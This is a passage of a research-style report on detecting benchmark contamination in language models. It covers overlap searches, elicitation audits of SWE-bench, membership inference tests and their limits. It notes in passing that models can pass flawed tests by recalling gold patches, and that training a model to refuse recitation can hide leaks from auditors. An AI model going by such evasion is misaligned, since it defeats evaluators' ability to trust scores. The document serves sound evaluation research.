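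| Planted copies | How many copies of each kind the search misses | That the developer treated the real data the same way |
| Hashed index | Whether exact runs of text are present | That the index covers all the data |
| Search of public corpora | Whether the items are in circulation | That the developer's data resemble the public data |

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues published test items and a script for developers to run on their training data, on their own machines. The script checks questions and answers separately and produces overlap scores for each item, which the researchers combine into a figure for each benchmark. Writer, which makes language models for businesses, ran the script on its pretraining and instruction data and found some overlap on 13 of 27 test sets. Few developers took part, which the researchers attributed to a lack of incentives. Privacy wasn't the main obstacle,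 since almost all the developers they dealt with were willing to share scores for individual items without identifying the items.

An auditor can test an overlap search with planted texts, much as with a canary filter. The auditor could write 180 new questions and, before the search, add 60 to the data as exact copies, 60 as edited copies and 60 as paraphrases. If the search found 45 of the edited copies, its detection rate for edited copies would be about 75%, give or take 11 points. The people running the search shouldn't know which texts the auditor planted, and someone has to remove any planted texts it missed before training starts. Planting the texts in randomly chosen files from every stage of training also tests whether the search reached those files.

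For a hashed index, the developer converts every n-gram in its training data to a hash, as in the commitments described earlier, and gives the auditor the list. The auditor hashes the test items and looks for matches. This method finds only exact matches, so it can't detect paraphrases or measure similarity. The index is also large, since ten trillion tokens contain about ten trillion 13-grams, whose hashes take up 80 terabytes at 8 bytes each before duplicates are removed. Anyone who has the list can also check whether a particular book or article is in the data, which developers facing copyright claims may not want.

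It is much easier for the owner of a private test set to send hashes to the developer than the other way around. The owner hashes the n-grams in the test items, and the developer searches its training data for matches. The developer learns only about text it already holds, so the auditor gets an exact-match search without revealing the test. The hashes for a benchmark of several thousand questions take up a few megabytes.

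Public corpora can't show what a closed model was trained on, but most developers crawl the same web. If a test item is in a public crawl, an auditor can reasonably ask the developers how they kept it out of the training data. Search tools are improving. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches trillion-token corpora for inexact matches and lists 36 matches with benchmark items that an exact search had missed. Failing to find an item is weaker evidence, because developers also train on licensed, synthetic and purpose-made data that isn't on the web.

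In the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3, Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which AI2 had reported results. The model's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and they think the copies likely caused the increase. AI2 had searched for overlap and published its method, but outsiders found the copies only because it had also published the data. AI2 has since fixed the error.

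## Asking the model to recite test material

An auditor who can't search the training data can look for memorization by showing the model part of a test item and checking whether it supplies details it could not have inferred. This method, called elicitation, needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on a closed model without log-probabilities or the developer's help.

An auditor could give a model the first sentence of the ferry question from the previous section. If the model continues with an island where a quarter of the passengers get off and seven people board, it has probably seen the question, because the first sentence doesn't hint at those numbers. If it only adds "How many passengers are now on the ferry?", the auditor can't tell whether it has seen the question. Liu's experiments showed that models can complete predictable text without having trained on it, so the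 useful evidence is in arbitrary details, such as numbers, names and the wording of a comment.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI used elicitation on SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives a model a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a patch (a change to the code), and hidden tests check whether it works. Each task also has a "gold patch", the fix the project's own programmers wrote.

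OpenAI first found signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests depended on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. If recall explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6.2 percentage points to a score on 500 tasks, though OpenAI doesn't make that estimate.

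It then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task, using GPT-5 to question them:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried to get the other model to reveal details of the task. It could change the system prompt, the question and the opening words of the model's reply, and adapt to earlier answers.
3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and labelled the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong".
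4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.
5. OpenAI staff reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

The most convincing published example comes from Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 gave it only the task ID `django__django-11099`. Although the ID contains no hint about usernames, Gemini described the bug, which let usernames end in a line break, and reproduced the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers.

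GPT-5.2 had more help, because GPT-5's prompt included the task's ID and a hint that something "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 named the right class and method and wrote the exact condition in the gold patch, `if username is None or password is None`. The hint contains the first half of that condition, and an experienced Django programmer might have guessed the rest.

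The Claude Opus 4.5 example is weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. GPT-5 asked about a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. OpenAI says the fix introduced these lines, but the gold patch deletes them. They were already in Astropy's public code, which a model receives when it takes the test. GPT-5's question had also explained what the fix did. Claude had evidently memorised some of Astropy's source code, but its reply doesn't show that it had seen the solution.

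OpenAI reports that when it used the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, contamination was much rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro in July because of broken tasks, and reported no new tests of recall at that time.

### Examples without rates

OpenAI published examples but not how many tasks received a strong label for each model. Readers can conclude that the models were trained on some of this material, but can't tell which model was trained on the most of it or how many of the 500 tasks leaked. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) complains that OpenAI never released labels for individual tasks and argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes checks for leaks.

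Rates would matter even more because OpenAI was auditing two of its rivals, using its own model to ask the questions and its own staff for the final review. It also audited one of its own models and described that model's contamination first. But it acknowledges that the models it compared differed in strength, and it chose which examples to publish.

The rates would also need a control, because GPT-5 had the answers and could reveal them through its questions. The judges could also make mistakes. Three models, 500 tasks and 15 turns make 22,500 replies, so if the two judges together wrongly passed one reply in 1,000 as strong evidence, they would produce about 22 false cases. To estimate the number of false labels, an auditor could run the same procedure on bug fixes from after the models' training cutoffs, again giving GPT-5 the answers. Strong labels on those tasks would have to come from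 GPT-5's hints, lucky guesses or the judges' mistakes. If 60 of 500 benchmark tasks and 5 of 500 recent ones earned the label, the auditor could attribute about 55 of the 60 to memory.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it reviewed, but these are a separate problem from leaks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the task didn't specify. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out, and another 5.1% had other problems. All 138 were tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, so the 59.4% figure isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark.

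Flawed tests make contamination more useful to a model. One task's tests import a function, `get_annotation`, whose name doesn't appear in the bug report. A model that fixes the bug without using that name fails, but one that remembers the original fix can pass. An auditor can therefore look for signs of recall in the tasks a model passes, without asking it to recite anything.

### Checking the model's own patches

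Anthropic looks for recall in the patches that its models write during the test. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a Claude-based auditor that compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the model had memorised the solution. The auditor counts distinctive matching comments as evidence, as well as matching code if the problem could have been solved in other ways. Anthropic instructs it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second, rule-based check flags patches that copy a lot of the gold patch's comments.

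Anthropic applied both checks to every attempt by Mythos Preview and two earlier Claude models. If any attempt by any of the models looked memorised, it dropped the problem for all of them and recalculated the scores. It repeated this at every threshold, because no single cutoff is obviously right. These are the scores before filtering:

| Benchmark | Problems | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead |
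|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |

At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8 to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. The model stayed well ahead at every threshold, although results became erratic when fewer than about 30 problems were left. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement.

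A 3.5-point change in the lead implies a large difference on the flagged problems. If the filter removes a fraction *f* of the problems, then

$$\text{lead on all} - \text{lead on the rest} = f \times (\text{lead on flagged} - \text{lead on the rest})$$

On the benchmark where Mythos Preview's lead narrowed most, an *f* between 8 and 15% means its lead must have been 23 to 44 points larger on the flagged problems than on the rest. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some harder problems that the earlier models couldn't solve. The way the filter selects problems could also explain part of it. A patch that resembles the gold patch usually passes, so the filter tends to flag problems that some model solved, and Mythos Preview solves the most.

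The lead between two models is also weak evidence of how much memorisation inflated either score. Suppose the filter removed 15% of SWE-bench Verified, or 75 problems, and Mythos Preview had solved all of them. Its score on the other 425 would be 92.8%, barely below the original 93.9%. But if it would have solved only half of the 75 without having seen the solutions, its clean score on all 500 would be 86.4%, 7.5 points below the original. The score on the remaining problems is a good estimate of the clean score only if the model would have done about as well on the flagged problems without memorisation, which is doubtful if they are harder.

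kmdupr33's *anthropic-error*, a short program posted on GitHub, simulates a newer model that solves half of the problems an older one failed. Each newly solved problem also gets a higher memorisation score. The newer model starts with a lead of about 10 points. Applying Anthropic's filter to those assumptions would leave a lead of about 4.5 points at a threshold of 0.7 and less than 1 point at 0.3. A lead that survives at 0.7 could therefore still come entirely from memorisation. One that survives much stricter filtering, as Anthropic reports, is better evidence of real improvement, provided that the auditor can recognise memorised patches. If it gave them the same scores as original ones, the lead would survive at every threshold. Anthropic doesn't report how many memorised patches the auditor misses or how many original ones it flags.

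Anthropic's later disclosures are less detailed. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post from the time of the Claude Opus 4.7 launch, reports that Anthropic said in a footnote to the announcement that the model's margin over Opus 4.6 held when problems showing signs of memorisation were excluded. Anthropic did not list the flagged problems or give the filtered score. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's own SWE-bench Pro score to warn that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

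In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. It refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for memorisation, so they can't tell whether the new model's own patches showed signs of it. Anthropic had previously described Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage", but now describes the leakage as "reduced". The Mythos 5.1 card no longer includes Verified, and it reports 81.2% on Pro without mentioning a memorisation check alongside the score.

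### What recall leaves open

A model can remember a solution without needing it. In one case in the Mythos Preview card, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution before it seemed to recall the gold patch. Its final answer contained the same helper functions as the gold patch. The auditor would be right to flag this answer, but the model would probably have passed without recalling the patch.

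Anthropic also found that its pretraining data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in research papers. To see whether this had raised the score, staff altered 100 questions so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on the altered questions than on the originals. This comparison showed no sign of inflation, though one this small could miss a gap of several points. Anthropic also found many of the images from another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, in its training data, but it couldn't write enough comparable variants, so it left the score out of the card.

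Recall also doesn't reveal where the model learned the material. SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, and the number in a task's ID is the number of the original change on GitHub. A model could learn what change 11099 did from Django's own history without being trained on the benchmark. The answer would then be in the training data even if the developer had removed every copy of the benchmark.

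In some tasks, the benchmark's text differs from its source. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, but the benchmark's description covers only the third. If a model given just the task's ID recited only the third bug report, it would probably have seen the benchmark's version. Few tasks are likely to differ this clearly from their source.

A model's failure to recite test material is harder to interpret than a successful recitation. The developer may have trained the model to refuse requests for verbatim text, or the auditor may have used the wrong prompt. GPT-4o-mini, for example, gave the BIG-bench canary for one spelling of the name but not another. Two of OpenAI's three published examples relied on writing the opening words of the model's reply, which some providers don't let users do. A model that practised on test items during reinforcement learning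 may also have learned to solve them without learning any text it could recite. How much a failure to recite should reassure an auditor depends on how likely the method is to detect a real leak.

### Which claims the evidence can support

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues described the evidence needed to support different claims about contamination. They audited nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs AI agents on coding, web and science benchmarks. For each, they asked whether answers could have reached the model during training, through searches during the test, or through the test software, such as in an example in the prompt.

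The study marked a route as closed only if there was complete evidence that it was blocked, and none of the 27 assessments met that standard. It confirmed leaks in only four of the nine set-ups, all involving the test software. For training, it found public tasks and solutions in eight of the nine, but couldn't establish whether the material was available before the models' training ended. The judgments were difficult, and the two people coding the evidence agreed on 90 of 117 before discussing their differences.

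The same team ran the file-location test on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on benchmark tasks than on comparison tasks, but the result was inconclusive. An earlier study had found that models located files better on the benchmark than on tasks from other projects. Yang and colleagues noticed that 31.7% of the benchmark bug reports and 28.6% of the comparison reports name the file. They removed the 98 pairs, out of 199, that contained such a report.

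| Claim about SWE-bench Verified | Does the file test support it? |
|---|---|
| Models locate files better on benchmark tasks than on similar fixes | Unclear, because the intervals include zero |
| The models trained on the benchmark | No, because clearer bug reports could also explain a gap |
| A certain share of the tasks leaked | No, because the test compares averages |
| Contamination inflated the benchmark score | No, because finding the right file is only part of fixing a bug |

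More pairs could settle the first claim but not the other three. To show that the models trained on the benchmark, an auditor would need comparison tasks that the models couldn't have seen, or evidence about the training data.

The team also tried a test closer to OpenAI's. They gave the models a bug report and the name of a changed file, asked them to reconstruct the fix, and used a program to look for exact lines from the gold patch. When they read a sample of the replies themselves, they found five that reproduced details specific to the original fix. The program had detected only one of these, and it had also flagged two replies that didn't reproduce such details. Yang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about how often models reproduce solutions. OpenAI doesn't report error rates from a comparable check of the judges in its SWE-bench audit, and Anthropic doesn't report them for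 its Claude-based auditor.

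## Statistical tests for training on a benchmark

Training on a test question raises the probability that a model gives to each token of the question, even if the model can't recite it. An auditor who can read log-probabilities can look for this effect by running the question through the model and recording the probability of every token. Judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data is called membership inference.

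### Loss and Min-K% Prob

The simplest score is the average loss, which is the pretraining loss divided by the length of the text. For a text *x* of *N* tokens,

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A low loss means that the model predicted the text well. But most words in any text are easy to predict, and they drown out the few that carry information. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K% Prob that uses only the hardest tokens. Their reasoning was that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model considers very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. If *E* is the set of the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, then

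$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x_i \in E} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

They set *k* to 20. The closer the score is to zero, the more likely it is that the model trained on the text.

Both scores can make a predictable text look like one the model was trained on. The example below uses invented probabilities for two ten-word texts, "Show your working and give your answer as a number" and "A ferry leaves the pier at noon with 48 passengers".

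| Text | Eight easier words | Two hardest words | Loss | Min-20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, never seen | 0.8 each | 0.2 each | 0.50 | −1.61 |
| Ferry sentence, before training on it | 0.5 each | 0.01 each | 1.48 | −4.61 |
| Ferry sentence, after training on it | 0.6 each | 0.05 each | 1.01 | −3.00 |

Training made the two hardest words of the ferry sentence five times as likely, yet the unseen instruction still looks more familiar on both scores. Any threshold that flags the ferry sentence therefore also flags the instruction. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to wrongly flag unseen texts made of common words. An auditor would want to compare the last two rows but can't, because the model in the middle row doesn't exist.

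Newer scores are meant to correct for predictability. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, subtract from the loss a multiple of the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about the next token. A low loss then counts for more where the model had many plausible tokens to choose from. The correction improved average detection modestly, by up to 3.5% over earlier methods.

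### Classifiers that never query the model

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen seen text as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on WikiMIA, which they built from 394 Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 and 394 about events from 2023 onwards. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the loss.

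Those figures are hard to interpret because the two groups of articles differ in more than whether the model trained on them. An article about 2023 contains many names that weren't in an older model's training data, so the model would assign it lower probabilities than an old article even if it had trained on neither. As an earlier section reported, a classifier that uses only the text can tell the two groups apart about 86% of the time. *Excess Separability* reports that Das and colleagues found such classifiers reach high AUCs on several widely used test sets for membership inference. A detector with a high AUC on these sets may therefore be detecting when a text was written.

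Most of the signal disappears when researchers split the texts fairly. *Excess Separability* cites work by Duan and colleagues, who compared training and held-out texts from The Pile on open Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. The standard scores distinguished the two barely better than guessing. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the training data, which the models went through about once, and to near-duplicates that make the distinction between seen and unseen texts less clear.

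Reading the model's internal activations doesn't obviously help either. In one study that the same paper cites, a classifier trained on activations reached an AUC of 0.54 for test sets that appeared once in the training data and 0.519 for those that appeared twice. More copies should make detection easier, so these results look like noise around the chance level of 0.5. *Excess Separability* tried a more careful version on models with known contamination and found nothing at either number of copies it tested. Only one result looked significant, and its *p*-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 after the paper allowed for the uncertainty in its correction.

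The Poisoned Chalice competition of 2026 gave a more encouraging result. Entrants had the weights of StarCoder2, an open coding model, and had to identify which source files it had trained on. To remove shortcuts, the organisers trained a classifier on the words in each file and kept only the files it misclassified. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) lists two entries and three standard methods. On the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2, the winner had an AUC of 0.773, while the other entry and the standard methods scored between 0.563 and 0.597. On Mellum, a model the entrants hadn't worked with, the winner scored 0.753. The other entry had reached 0.66 in its own tests but only 0.591 in the final.

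*SERSEM* (Dikici, Kara and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning method, which gives comments and "TODO" notes 100 times as much weight as brackets and operators, because any competent model can predict the brackets. The method then trains small classifiers on the model's activations, using thousands of files already labelled as seen or unseen. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, an AUC of 0.773 means catching about 28% of the seen files while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones.

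Some of the winning method's lead may still come from the data, because the seen and unseen files came from two different collections. Keeping only the files that a word-based classifier got wrong also leaves a pattern, in which the words predict the wrong label. A method that trains on labelled examples can learn to reverse that pattern, but a method that uses only the loss can't. An auditor who doesn't know what a model trained on has no labelled examples.

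### The ordering test

One test avoids the need for comparable unseen texts by comparing a benchmark with reordered copies of itself. The order of items in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model that never saw the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, whereas a model trained on the whole file may have learned which item follows which.

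The auditor joins the items into one long text in the published order and records its log-probability, *L*₀. They then shuffle the items *m* times and record the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions, *L*₁ to *L*ₘ. The *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : L_j \ge L_0\}}{m+1}$$

where the symbol # counts the shuffles that score at least as high as the published order. With 99 shuffles, two of which beat the published order, *p* is 3/100.

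If the published order is random and the model is independent of it, the probability of a false positive at a *p*-value threshold of 0.05 is at most 5%. Under those conditions, all *m* + 1 versions are random orders of the same items, so the published one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The probability that it ranks in the top *j* places is therefore at most *j*/(*m* + 1). The test doesn't require knowing the training data or how hard the items are, since every version contains the same items.

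Shuffling a whole benchmark many times is expensive, and 99 shuffles can't give a *p*-value below 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into *r* consecutive pieces, or shards, and shuffle the items only within each one. For shard *i* they compute

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

and test whether the average of the *s*ᵢ is above zero:

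$$t = \frac{\bar{s}}{\text{sd}(s)/\sqrt{r}}$$

This can give very small *p*-values because a slight preference for the published order adds up over the shards. The guarantee is now approximate and holds for a large number of independent shards.

Oren and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of Wikipedia text in which they had planted ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The test missed all three sets that they planted once, with *p*-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least 10 times, with *p*-values of at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹. In a talk on the paper, Oren and colleagues put the detection rate at about 50% for two to four copies. The test may or may not detect contamination at the five copies used in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, which could raise scores by as much as 4 points after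 later training.

Oren and colleagues also applied the test to LLaMA 2, Mistral-7B, Pythia and GPT-2 XL. Of the 31 results, the only striking one was a *p*-value of 0.001 for Mistral on ARC-Easy, which they treat as borderline. If the tests were independent and no model had been exposed to the benchmarks, at least one *p*-value that low would turn up about 3% of the time.

The guarantee fails if the published order isn't random. Many files number their items, sort them by topic or place near-duplicates side by side, and a model may assign such an order a higher probability even if it has never seen the file. For 14 of MMLU's 57 files, the test flagged a model that could not have trained on them, either GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical papers. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark owners to shuffle their items before release and to announce that they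 have done so. This takes little effort, but it can't be done for a file that is already in circulation.

The test also detects only copies of the file or of long stretches of it. It has no power if the items leaked one at a time, in a different order, or paraphrased. Fine-tuning usually presents items separately and in random order, so a developer could train on an entire benchmark at that stage without the test detecting it.

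### Dataset inference

An auditor can pool evidence from many items if the evidence from a single item is too weak to use. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) introduced a method of this kind for settling copyright disputes, in which a neutral arbiter with access to log-probabilities tests whether a model trained on an author's work. The method requires a suspect set, such as a benchmark, and a reference set of comparable texts that the model can't have seen.

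1. Compute several membership scores, such as the loss and Min-K% Prob, for every text in both sets.
2. Divide each set in half.
3. On one half, fit a linear formula that combines the scores so as to separate suspect texts from reference texts as well as possible.
4. Apply the formula to the other half and use a *t*-test to check whether the suspect texts look more familiar on average.

A *p*-value below 0.1 counts as a detection. A score with an AUC of 0.54 is nearly useless for judging one text, and if the scores are bell-shaped, it corresponds to an average difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Pooling 1,000 texts on each side gives a *t*-statistic of 0.14 × √(1,000/2), or about 3.1, and a *p*-value of about 0.001. But if a difference in style or difficulty shifts the average score by 0.14 standard deviations, the *p*-value is the same, whether or not the model trained on any of the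 texts.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for auditors who have no reference set. They make one:

1. Cut the suspect texts into short passages and divide these into two pools.
2. Train a small language model, the generator, on one pool.
3. Split each passage in the other pool into a beginning and an ending, and have the generator write a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated ones become the reference set.
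4. Train one classifier to tell real endings from generated ones using only the text, and another using the text plus the suspect model's membership scores.
5. Test whether the membership scores make the separation significantly better.

The text-only classifier is meant to account for any difference in style between real and generated endings, so that the remaining signal reflects only the model's familiarity with the real ones.

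CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, takes a different approach. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, observed that showing a model one example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps it predict the next, because the example reveals the format and vocabulary. A model that has trained on the dataset knows these already, and the example may disrupt what it has memorised. For each item *x*, the auditor records the average log-probability of its tokens with and without another item in front of it, and computes

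$$\Delta(x) = \log p(x \text{ after another item}) - \log p(x \text{ alone})$$

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. A score above 80% suggests contamination, one below 60% suggests none, and anything in between is inconclusive.

In tests on models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. But the seen datasets were mostly parts of large training corpora and the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news, so the two groups were different kinds of text. A fairer experiment fine-tuned four models on one dataset at a time, and the score for that dataset always rose above 90%. However, fine-tuning on some MMLU questions also raised the score for unseen MMLU questions. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data, because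 training on similar material has the same effect.

### How the methods do on benchmarks

The original tests of these methods mostly used large bodies of text and models with simple training histories. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried all three on benchmark-sized datasets and on models that had gone through several rounds of training. They audited 25 models and knew the right answer in 335 cases. The methods got 201 of these right, or 60%. Inconclusive CoDeC scores don't count as correct.

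| What they tested | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc | CoDeC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia models, samples of The Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 56 of 96 |
| OLMo 2 models, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 | 34 of 51 |
| Medical and Polish models, specialised data | 65 of 94 | Not tested | 46 of 94 | 111 of 188 |
| All | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 | 201 of 335 |

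LLM Dataset Inference did well on The Pile, where the seen and unseen texts were comparable. Its only misses there were on web pages from Common Crawl. CoDeC flagged every sample, seen or unseen, so it got half of them right.

The OLMo 2 results are more worrying for an auditor. Many benchmarks have a training split that developers may train on and a test split that they should not. OLMo 2 had trained on the training split of GSM8K but on neither split of MMLU or of DROP, a reading test. LLM Dataset Inference flagged all three training splits at all three model sizes, so six of its nine detections were false alarms. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's two splits can differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that the method flagged these differences as evidence of training. Always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 15 of 18 cases, better than LLM Dataset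 Inference or CoDeC and about as good as the post-hoc method.

The post-hoc method failed on The Pile because 2,000 texts per set were too few for the generator to learn to write good endings. The text-only classifier spotted the generated endings with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, so the membership scores added little. Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test with a generator trained on nearly all of the relevant text. The text-only AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the method got 23 of 32 cases right instead of 12. A benchmark rarely has enough text to train such a generator, and GSM8K's test split was too small even to run the method.

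Small datasets were also a problem with the specialised models. Some sets for the Polish models had only about 1,150 or 1,600 examples, and LLM Dataset Inference often missed data used to fine-tune those models. It also missed the training split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in every medical model.

Every case of real exposure in these experiments involved training data or a training split, rather than the leaked test split a benchmark auditor is usually looking for. A leaked test split may be harder to detect. The reference set has to be unseen, but many developers legitimately train on the obvious choice, the training split of the same benchmark.

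Zarzecki and colleagues also ran the methods on Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, whose training data are not fully public. Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference didn't flag on GSM8K's training split, and it had consistently lower CoDeC scores. The researchers infer that Google probably didn't train it on that split. The contrast with the other families is some evidence for this, but a method that missed MedQA in every medical model could also have missed GSM8K in Gemma 3. They tested no model above 27 billion parameters and used the methods' default settings, so careful tuning might improve on 60%. They conclude that such tests can supplement records of the training data but can't replace them.

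### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

The false alarms on OLMo 2 illustrate a more general objection. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that membership inference can't provide convincing evidence that a developer trained on a particular text, however good the methods become. To accuse a developer, one has to show that the test would rarely give the same result for an innocent one. The false-positive rate is

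$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus x)}\left[\,T(f, x) \text{ is in the range that counts as a detection}\,\right]$$

Here *D* without *x* is the developer's training data minus the disputed text, *f* is a model trained on it, and *T* is the test score. Measuring this probability would require retraining the model many times without *x*. An outsider doesn't have the data or the training procedure, and even the developer couldn't afford to retrain a large model that many times.

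Auditors therefore estimate the false-positive rate by running the test on other texts that the model hasn't seen, but the rate for those texts may differ from the rate for *x*. Suppose half of all models trained without *x* predict it perfectly, while no such model predicts any other unseen text well. Testing the other texts would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for *x* is 50%.

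Zhang, Das and colleagues find a flaw in each of the usual sources of unseen texts. Texts from after the training cutoff differ in topic and style, as in WikiMIA. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the stated cutoff may be wrong, and the developer may have crawled the source a year earlier, in which case the model was trained on neither group. *LLM Dataset Inference* suggests that an author could use unpublished drafts, but a final draft is usually more polished than earlier ones, and publishing it affects what other people write on the web. In an example from Zhang, Das and colleagues, J.K. Rowling picks the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also includes Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on the books will still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because it was trained on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

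This last point matters less for benchmarks than for copyright. An author has to show that the developer copied the book itself, but an auditor would also want to know if a model had learned the answers to test items from web pages that discuss them, since that is contamination too. Randomly holding back a comparable set of test items would answer most of the other objections, because chance alone would have decided which items were published.

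The argument does not apply to tests that rely on a random choice by the data's owner, such as ranking a canary string among random alternatives. Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept tests based on watermarks, for the same reason, and on long word-for-word recitation, which they argue is very unlikely unless the model was trained on the text. The argument also does not apply to the ordering test if the owner shuffled the items, because the published order is then a random draw from all possible orders. If the owner made no random choice before release, an auditor has no comparable guarantee, and a *p*-value from dataset inference is only as reliable as the reference set.

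### After reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't directly raise the probability of a text, so Tao and colleagues test for a different effect. When a model is rewarded repeatedly on the same problem, its solutions tend to narrow to a single line of reasoning. Their method, Self-Critique, has the model solve a problem, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. It compares the entropy at each token across the two solutions. If the two entropy sequences are very similar, the model has had difficulty producing a different line of reasoning, which suggests that it was trained on the problem.

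Tao and colleagues tested Self-Critique by adding half the problems from two years of AIME, among other sets, to the reinforcement learning data of small open models. Its AUC was up to 30% higher than that of methods that performed close to chance. But each year of AIME has only 30 problems, so a comparison for one year has 15 seen problems and 15 unseen ones. With so few problems, an AUC near 0.7 would have a margin of error of about 0.19. Calculating the entropy also requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which providers of closed models rarely release, although Tao and colleagues call the method black-box.

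*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal activations. It reports that contaminated problems produce unusual activations, which react more strongly to small changes in the input, and that the deviations build up from layer to layer. Combining these measurements worked better than methods based on the model's output, but it requires the weights. An outside auditor can use neither method on a closed model trained with reinforcement learning.

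### Without log-probabilities

When a provider returns only text, an auditor can estimate a model's familiarity with a document by sampling. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the model the beginning of a text, collect many continuations and measure how much of the real continuation they reproduce. Unlike elicitation, this doesn't require a complete recitation, and more samples tend to improve the result. On WikiMIA, the method reached an AUC of 0.64 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an earlier text-only method. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that some of that may reflect the articles' dates, and they built a harder set from old and new versions of the same articles. Newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test. The researchers interpret this as better privacy protection, but it also makes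 a clean result weaker evidence that a model wasn't trained on the text.

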